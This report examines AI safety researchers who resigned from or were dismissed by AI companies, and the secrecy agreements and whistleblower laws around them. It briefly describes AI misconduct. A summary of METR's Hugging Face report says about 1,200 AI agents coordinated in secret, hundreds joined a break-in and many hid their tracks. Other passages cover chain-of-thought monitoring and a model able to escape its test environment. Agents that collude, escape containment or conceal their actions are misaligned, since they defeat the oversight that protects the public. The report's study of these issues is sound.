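There is some evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. But people who leave to found a rival also add a company to the race. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). It now has shareholders who expect growth, the kind of pressure that a focus on research was supposed to reduce.

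Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists Paul Christiano among the safety-minded people who left OpenAI in the same period. He founded a research nonprofit instead of joining Anthropic, and its evaluation team later became METR, which now has six people working inside Anthropic. His exit therefore led, indirectly and after several years, to a form of outside oversight.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

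In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Transformer describes the promise as 20% of the company's total computing power, which would have been far more, since OpenAI kept buying chips. Safety researchers need computing power to test their ideas by training and running models.

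When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was sometimes "struggling for compute" and found its research harder and harder to finish. He did not say what share of compute the team received. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and that the team never received close to 20%. Outsiders can't check this without figures from OpenAI, but Leike's account is consistent with it.

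OpenAI closed the team on 17 May, the week both of its leaders left, and said it would integrate the group more deeply across its research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike the next day. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and that delaying releases for this would be acceptable, Axios reported. They answered his complaint that the company put products first, but did not mention the 20% promise.

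Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. William Saunders and Ryan Lowe, who both worked on alignment, had left in February and March. The policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe left in April, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

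Two rough measures indicate how much these departures reduced OpenAI's safety staff. Transformer found that, of ten people who had contributed to the research side of a December 2023 announcement about Superalignment grants, only three still worked at OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The first measure covers only the people named on one post, and the second is a critic's estimate, but both suggest a loss over a few months well beyond ordinary turnover.

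Leike's resignation was a smaller loss to the field than to OpenAI, because he joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued similar work there. Researchers also move the other way. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, left Anthropic for OpenAI. Safety researchers who change employers can still use what they know and may gain influence at the new company, but the old company may not replace them with someone who shares their worries.

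### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* dates the move to May, but International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) puts him at OpenAI until July.

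He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed much of the thread in Turkish, shows that he judged his two employers differently. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first.

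Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was hopeful about agreements among American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and said that might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

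In a New York Times interview that The Irish Times republished, he described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped". He had watched models improve at mathematics faster than he expected, and the Hugging Face attack added to his fear that companies were losing control of what they built. Mint reports that before leaving, he took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered a job in safety research there. He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

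#### How much his word was worth

The thread, Coxon's first post on X, drew nearly 76 million views within hours, International Business Times reported. Some readers suspected a marketing stunt. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job", in a reply reprinted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Bremmer's doubt is reasonable for Coxon's description of Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to what Coxon said about OpenAI, where he had spent most of his three years. Colleagues who had been at Anthropic much longer also publicly supported him.

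Resigning cost Coxon money, though less than it first appeared. The Standard reported that he left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested, about ten weeks before the company went public. But he kept equity in OpenAI that could be worth a small fortune. At Stanford University in November, he called that equity "blood money" and admitted that he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to donate the whole stake to AI safety organisations. Keeping the shares for a while gave listeners less reason to believe him on the basis of his sacrifice, but it did not make his warning less likely to be true.

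His thread contained no internal documents or new test results, and it persuaded people mainly because of who he was and how plainly he wrote. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI about a month later, gave outsiders more to examine. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could answer that claim by saying whom it has hired. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with layers of protection so that one human error could not cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam, who had defended critics of OpenAI the year before, called the core of Robinson's argument "substantial and correct".

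#### Colleagues at four companies

One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and that this was good, The Irish Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, posted that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent systems safe. He also stressed that today's models pose relatively little risk, according to International Business Times. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to rise with seniority at AI companies.

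Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would "kill us all". Researchers at Meta also discussed the posts, but none spoke out by name in the newspaper's account. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that two safety researchers, Joe Benton at Anthropic and Josh Engels at Google, left within days after Coxon did. Engels told NBC News, "There are no adults in the room."

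Thezvi describes Coxon as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", which Kuran wrote about. The messages at Anthropic fit that description, since colleagues recognised an opinion they had shared mostly in private. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, gave an explanation that also fits. He said in the New York Times report republished by The Irish Times that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. But many employees had already signed the July petition. The unusual thing in September was how bluntly they talked about extinction.

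#### Congress and the New York hearing

The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Democrats, including Senators Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, led the calls for new rules, and several Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI, and Representative Nathaniel Moran said Congress could not ignore the subject. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning.

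Coxon gave politicians a reason to talk about AI that week, but much of the legislation they pointed to already existed in some form. Cruz mentioned a bill he was preparing with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for "quite a while". Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits the same month. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and California's governor signed a law on AI auditors. These were probably not responses to Coxon, despite the timing, because the legislature had passed the California bill before he spoke and a large company is unlikely to settle its position on federal law overnight.

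His advice to Congress changed. Mint reported that on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told NBC that lawmakers should let the leading companies regulate themselves while Congress worked on longer-term rules, because the companies' leaders wanted to slow down. By November, according to The Standard, he was telling AFP that only political action would slow the companies. These positions are easier to reconcile if he meant self-regulation as a stopgap, but a legislator could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two interviews.

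Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI "on the current path", Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Kokotajlo also testified, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. The council was considering a city-run "kill switch" for dangerous systems, and Coxon thought it might help for a while. He told members that the most advanced development had to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

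Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared at the same hearing, where Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, she added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would stay in control. That is a demanding standard for a company to state in public, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence suggests that nobody could yet meet it for such a system. The exchange happened partly because of the city's legal powers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send someone only after Menin's office warned of subpoenas.

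Nearly three months after the resignation, it was still unclear what Congress would do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres are a separate grievance for many voters, so the poll is a poor measure of Coxon's influence. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

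#### Four days before Amodei's essay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon cannot have been the source of Amodei's interest in slowing down, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause in June and Amodei had signed the July petition. By the end of August he could also read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to the summary in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), the report found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated in secret, about 700 had taken part in the break-in and many had tried to cover their tracks. Reading that might have led a chief executive to speak out even if nobody had resigned.

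The essay went further than the petition, but Coxon's resignation was only one of several events in the six weeks between them. It could have affected when Amodei published or how directly he wrote. Some of his employees were publicly agreeing with Coxon, and workers at several companies were pressing their executives for a pause. The resignation is a weaker explanation for the essay's most concrete part, the commitment to host embedded evaluators, because METR had already run a small trial at Anthropic in March.

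A dated draft of Amodei's essay would be better evidence than the four-day gap, which shows only that Coxon spoke early enough to have made a difference. If Amodei had written most of the essay in August, Coxon could at most have changed the wording or brought forward the publication date. If he began on 9 September, the resignation would look much more important.

### Staying or leaving

Coxon made the strongest case for leaving, directed at companies that say they take part in the race to make it safer. In the version of his thread printed by Yeniçağ, he called this an arrogant gamble that a private company had no business making, and said people should be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed before they joined it. He moved to a safety team but, according to Mint, said that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

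Hubinger accepts nearly all of Coxon's premises but stayed at Anthropic. If Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligent systems, someone has to find one, and the researchers who can experiment on the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* makes a similar argument by comparing AI safety to spaceflight, where people can study the dangers from the ground but can't fully test a spacecraft without going to space. Hubinger also said publicly, while still working at Anthropic, that it had no plan, so it is possible to speak freely without leaving. Whether his colleagues can safely do the same depends on how the company treats less senior critics.

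The two men disagree mainly about what an extra year of safety work at a frontier developer achieves. A worried researcher who leaves makes things worse if the work makes dangerous systems safer than they would otherwise be, but one who stays contributes to the race if the company mostly uses the work to justify continuing. Nobody can measure this effect well, and it probably varies by job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so Anthropic lost little internal scrutiny when he left. The loss was greater with Benton and with Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

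Turner, an alignment researcher, tried persuasion before he left Google DeepMind over its agreement with the Pentagon. He gathered more than 250 colleagues behind a petition and sent the lab's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal, NDTV reports, so the company had already heard his argument when he resigned.

No public count compares safety staffing before and after the departures of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replaced the people who left. A few well-known departures are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees. After a public resignation, a company might even hire more safety researchers to reassure staff and regulators, and still lose the people most willing to object.

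Some who left wanted others to stay and push harder. In 2024, Leike urged his former colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building". Coxon asked researchers to imagine starting a training run for a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind, and to use the moment to demand different conditions. He acknowledged his own exit would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

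## Secrecy agreements, equity and dismissal

Jacob Coxon gave up part of his Anthropic shares when he resigned, but he still had his stake in OpenAI. Most employees who consider speaking out have less to fall back on. Contracts restrict what they can say, much of their wealth may be in shares they can't sell, and some need their job to stay in the country. If they complain and stay, the company can dismiss them and give another reason for the dismissal.

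### What a critic can lose

A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to disclose private company information, such as a model's design or unpublished test results, and usually still applies after they leave. Almost every technology company uses one. Safety researchers' evidence of danger is often confidential too, so they can say publicly that they are worried but can't share the test results that worried them.

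A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it is true and based on public information. A former employee who has signed one could breach it by telling a journalist that the company's latest safety report seems to lack detail.

Equity makes these agreements harder to refuse. Employees of private companies typically earn shares over several years, a process called vesting. They usually can't sell vested shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and controls. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that this gives AI companies unusual leverage, including the power to make staff sign broad secrecy terms. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative and wants stronger legal protection, but the mechanism is straightforward. The company decides who can take part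 in a tender offer, so employees who expect to sell shares have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 should weaken this leverage over vested shares, since staff will eventually be able to sell them on the open market. Employees who leave or lose their jobs still normally forfeit unvested shares.

A work visa can make dismissal even harder on an employee. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. An application for permanent residence may also depend on the employer. These risks can influence an employee even if the company never mentions them.

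Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Dismissal for cause, meaning for misconduct, harms the employee more because it can affect severance pay and, under some share plans, even vested equity. An accusation of mishandling secrets is especially harmful to a safety researcher, because the next employer will also have to trust them with secrets.

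### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred signers from revealing that it existed. If he refused, he stood to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he said the equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

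Vox reported on the agreements in May. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but its presence in those documents made it hard to explain as a mistake limited to the exit paperwork.

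The company soon told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In June, after further press reports, it said it would let current and former employees take part in share sales on equal terms. Their confidentiality obligations stayed in place.

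Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause, but it could pressure people to sign without being used, because those who feared losing their equity signed and kept it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign exposed the threat because he was willing to lose the money. Few employees could make that choice with most of their family's savings.

According to Press Herald (2024), OpenAI whistleblowers complained that summer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then joined other senators in questioning OpenAI about its treatment of staff. Whistleblower Network News reported that the senators had asked Altman about agreements that might have kept employees from reporting risks to regulators.

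### Two dismissals with competing explanations

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. In a podcast two months later, which thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, he said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its key secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board and received a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

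OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. About six months earlier, he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

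These accounts overlap. Aschenbrenner admits that he shared a document, and OpenAI may have had a rule against sharing it. A manager could enforce a real rule and still choose a harsher penalty because the employee had gone to the board. Evidence of how OpenAI treated others who shared similar documents would help show whether that happened here, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president responsible for product policy, lost her job at OpenAI in January 2026. She had objected to "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for adult content, partly because checks on users' ages might not work. She had also raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of these objections. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and cited "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating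 against anyone.

The timing justifies asking questions but is weak evidence of retaliation. Objecting to risky launches is a normal part of a product policy executive's job, so a dismissal at almost any time would have followed an objection. She also can't easily clear her name when the public hasn't seen the complaint against her.

### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

#### Monitorability and the work with METR

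Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all wanted to preserve a safety method that relies on reading a model's reasoning. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out intermediate steps on an internal scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can check the scratchpad for signs of a plan to cheat. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

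By the summer of 2026, AI company staff were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had given Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

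Greenblatt was also helping with the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, as a contractor hired by METR to analyse the agents' logs. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the inquiry, talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was inspecting OpenAI's records with permission while urging the industry to give up a type of design that OpenAI was reportedly developing. Safety staff had good reasons to talk to him, but those conversations were also a reasonable place for a security officer to look for a leak.

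#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

Security officers called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The officers found that some of the three had set messages in these chats to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, by the Free Press Journal, dates the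 dismissals to 1 October.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and both Redwood and METR, where he now works, say they take confidentiality seriously.

#### The reasons each researcher heard

The three say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. The table combines their accounts with OpenAI's public answers, as reported by The Wall Street Journal and KJZZ.

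| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He used unapproved channels to talk to an outsider, and OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing, and disappearing messages are basic good security | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
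| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets and kept his managers informed | The same answer on Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she asked IT to remove it, and she opened a sensitive email by accident | The access itself was not a problem |

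According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang told the executive within minutes of opening the email and asked IT again to remove her access. Her phone had merged the two inboxes, so she couldn't easily tell whose messages she was reading. If the access wasn't a problem, OpenAI must have objected to something else she did, but it has not said what.

#### The letter and the reply

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. A research leader responded in a staff memo on 7 October, saying the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and the three posted the letter on X the next day. Besides asking for outside evaluators, they had urged OpenAI not to make its models any harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring for safety. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with external safety groups. They had heard a rumour that they had shared a board-level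 memo, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text reprinted by Financial Express. They praised the three researchers for challenging ideas, and said they would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

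Balesni first claimed that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. He sounded less certain after the Journal's longer account appeared. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

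#### What each side accepts

Both sides accept that OpenAI investigated a leak, that some of the researchers talked to Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They also agree, at least publicly, that OpenAI should keep its models monitorable and bring in outside evaluators.

The dispute is over whether the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, whether the rules were clear and whether OpenAI has given its real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, a broader charge than leaking to The Information. It could clear them of that leak and still defend the dismissals.

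Outsiders don't know which documents or messages OpenAI objected to, or what the further breach of trust was. They also don't know who leaked the story, whether the three lost any equity, or what happened to the other employees whom security officers questioned. If those employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look weaker.

Thezvi quotes a commentator who noted that the three had been central to the pacing petition, the METR inquiry and the effort to set a shared industry standard on monitorability. It is suspicious that all three lost their jobs together. But such work requires constant contact with outsiders, so the people who do it are also the most likely to break a rule on outside contact, knowingly or by accident.

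#### The letter from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

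The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI did. As members of the minority party, the lawmakers could not compel it to answer. That may change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A committee could then demand the investigation file, including any evidence that supports OpenAI.

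### Why AI companies need secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its model designs. Stealing a finished model means copying a very large set of files, but someone can pass on a design idea in a short conversation. The company can't take the idea back, and it could save a competitor months of expensive experiments. Foreign governments may be interested too. In the weeks before the Journal's account of the Signal chats, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal. Anthropic, which gives METR much wider access, also tells staff not to share model architectures.

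A leak can also make AI less safe. If rivals learn that a less readable design performs better, they have a reason to copy it. Korbak and his co-authors make this point in their own defence, saying the article in The Information damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Aschenbrenner had complained that OpenAI did not protect its secrets well enough. In 2024 a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz asked OpenAI how it would stop adversaries from stealing its models and how staff could raise concerns without reprisal, so the senators apparently thought a company should be able to do both.

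Employees can't each decide what an outside contractor may know. If Korbak could share whatever he judged harmless, a less careful colleague could too. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if a phone is stolen, as Korbak argues, but they also delete the record that might show whether someone leaked, which leaves an innocent person with less evidence. Executives may be slower to open their systems to METR if they don't know what their staff are telling it.

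Thezvi, who often criticizes OpenAI, accepts that the company may also have legal or ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it had no good reason to dismiss Aschenbrenner, and no evidence that it had one. Thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI had told him made the company look worse, which would give it an incentive to explain less next time.

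### When staff cannot tell what the rules are

OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The three say the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry as it went along. Both could be right, since a ban on sharing model designs may have been clear while nobody had decided which app Korbak should use to discuss logs with a METR contractor, or how much context he could give.

Unclear limits on what staff can share also affect those who never broke a rule. A researcher who doesn't know where the limit is will probably stay well away from it. Even if she would never have considered sharing a secret design, she may stop answering an evaluator's questions about how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI then loses the outside scrutiny it says it wants, and it may never notice, because nobody reports the conversations that staff avoid.

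OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without discussing the three. It could say whether staff may use Signal with an approved evaluator, whether they may set messages to disappear, and who can authorise them to share a draft proposal. It could also say whether a first breach normally leads to a warning or dismissal. These rules would protect its secrets better than a dismissal that nobody outside the inquiry can interpret.

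Under the terms OpenAI announced in November for outside assessors, those at Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people. But employees who aren't on the list now know that OpenAI would find out if they approached an assessor, which would discourage anyone whose concern involves their own managers.

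Outsiders often can't get this information any other way. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

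Even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get records from an AI company. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested this claim yet. If it is true, an employee who could explain which records exist would be very useful to investigators, and would also know how much OpenAI wanted to keep those records private.

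### Evidence of a chilling effect

Secrecy agreements can keep people quiet even when no court would enforce them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know that the terms are unenforceable. This is good evidence of the effect, but it doesn't measure how many people at AI companies stay silent.

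There is less direct evidence from OpenAI. Korbak reports that former colleagues are frightened, but his account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, although he probably knows whom to ask. Wang warned remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. She was predicting how they would feel, and her warning may have made some of them more afraid.

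Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would legal advice or a sensible reluctance to take sides without seeing the evidence.

Complaints about limits on speech at OpenAI go back further. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. Miles Brundage announced his departure that October, after more than six years of working on AI policy at OpenAI. According to Fortune, he too said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. The two accounts support each other, but both concern published research, and an employee who can't publish a paper may still feel free to complain to a manager.

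Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did tolerate dissent before October. Hundreds of its employees signed the pacing petition in July 2026, many under their own names, so the earlier dismissals had not silenced everyone. Balesni posted while working there that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak publicly criticised the company and praised it for letting him. But colleagues who saw both men lose their jobs may now read those posts differently.

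OpenAI staff have probably become somewhat more reluctant to speak up since October, given the abrupt dismissals and the lack of a specific explanation, but nobody has published data on this. An anonymous staff survey would help, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October. Apollo's assessors, who plan to spend four months inside the company, might notice if people avoid them. But under the November terms they would struggle to tell whether an employee was afraid to talk or wasn't on the approved list.

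## What whistleblower law covers

A whistleblower law can override a confidentiality agreement, but only for certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. Most US laws for private companies protect only reports of illegal acts, a limit that *A Right to Warn* criticized in 2024. These laws therefore leave out many AI risks. For example, US law doesn't require a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable.

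Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the difficulty. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who noticed beforehand that a model could escape its test environment and told a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of dangers as well as crimes, but it protects only government employees.

Congress has usually filled such gaps one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this pattern to a 1978 law for nuclear energy. AI has no equivalent yet, though general laws can help if a company has also lied to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff at listed companies who report securities fraud, and it has covered Anthropic's employees since November 2026. But if a company had accurately described alarming test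 results to shareholders, there would be no fraud to report.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees |
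| California, general law | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agency, manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Lawsuit, temporary court orders; state penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of any law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor; public body, usually after telling a supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
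| Illinois, AI law (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | Mainly those of the general law |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Breaches of state or federal law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agency, supervisor, senior officer, board member, or a supervisor at a contracted organisation | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
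| EU, Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Staff, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Internal channel or authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each country; employer must justify the dismissal |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer or listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Compensation without an upper limit |
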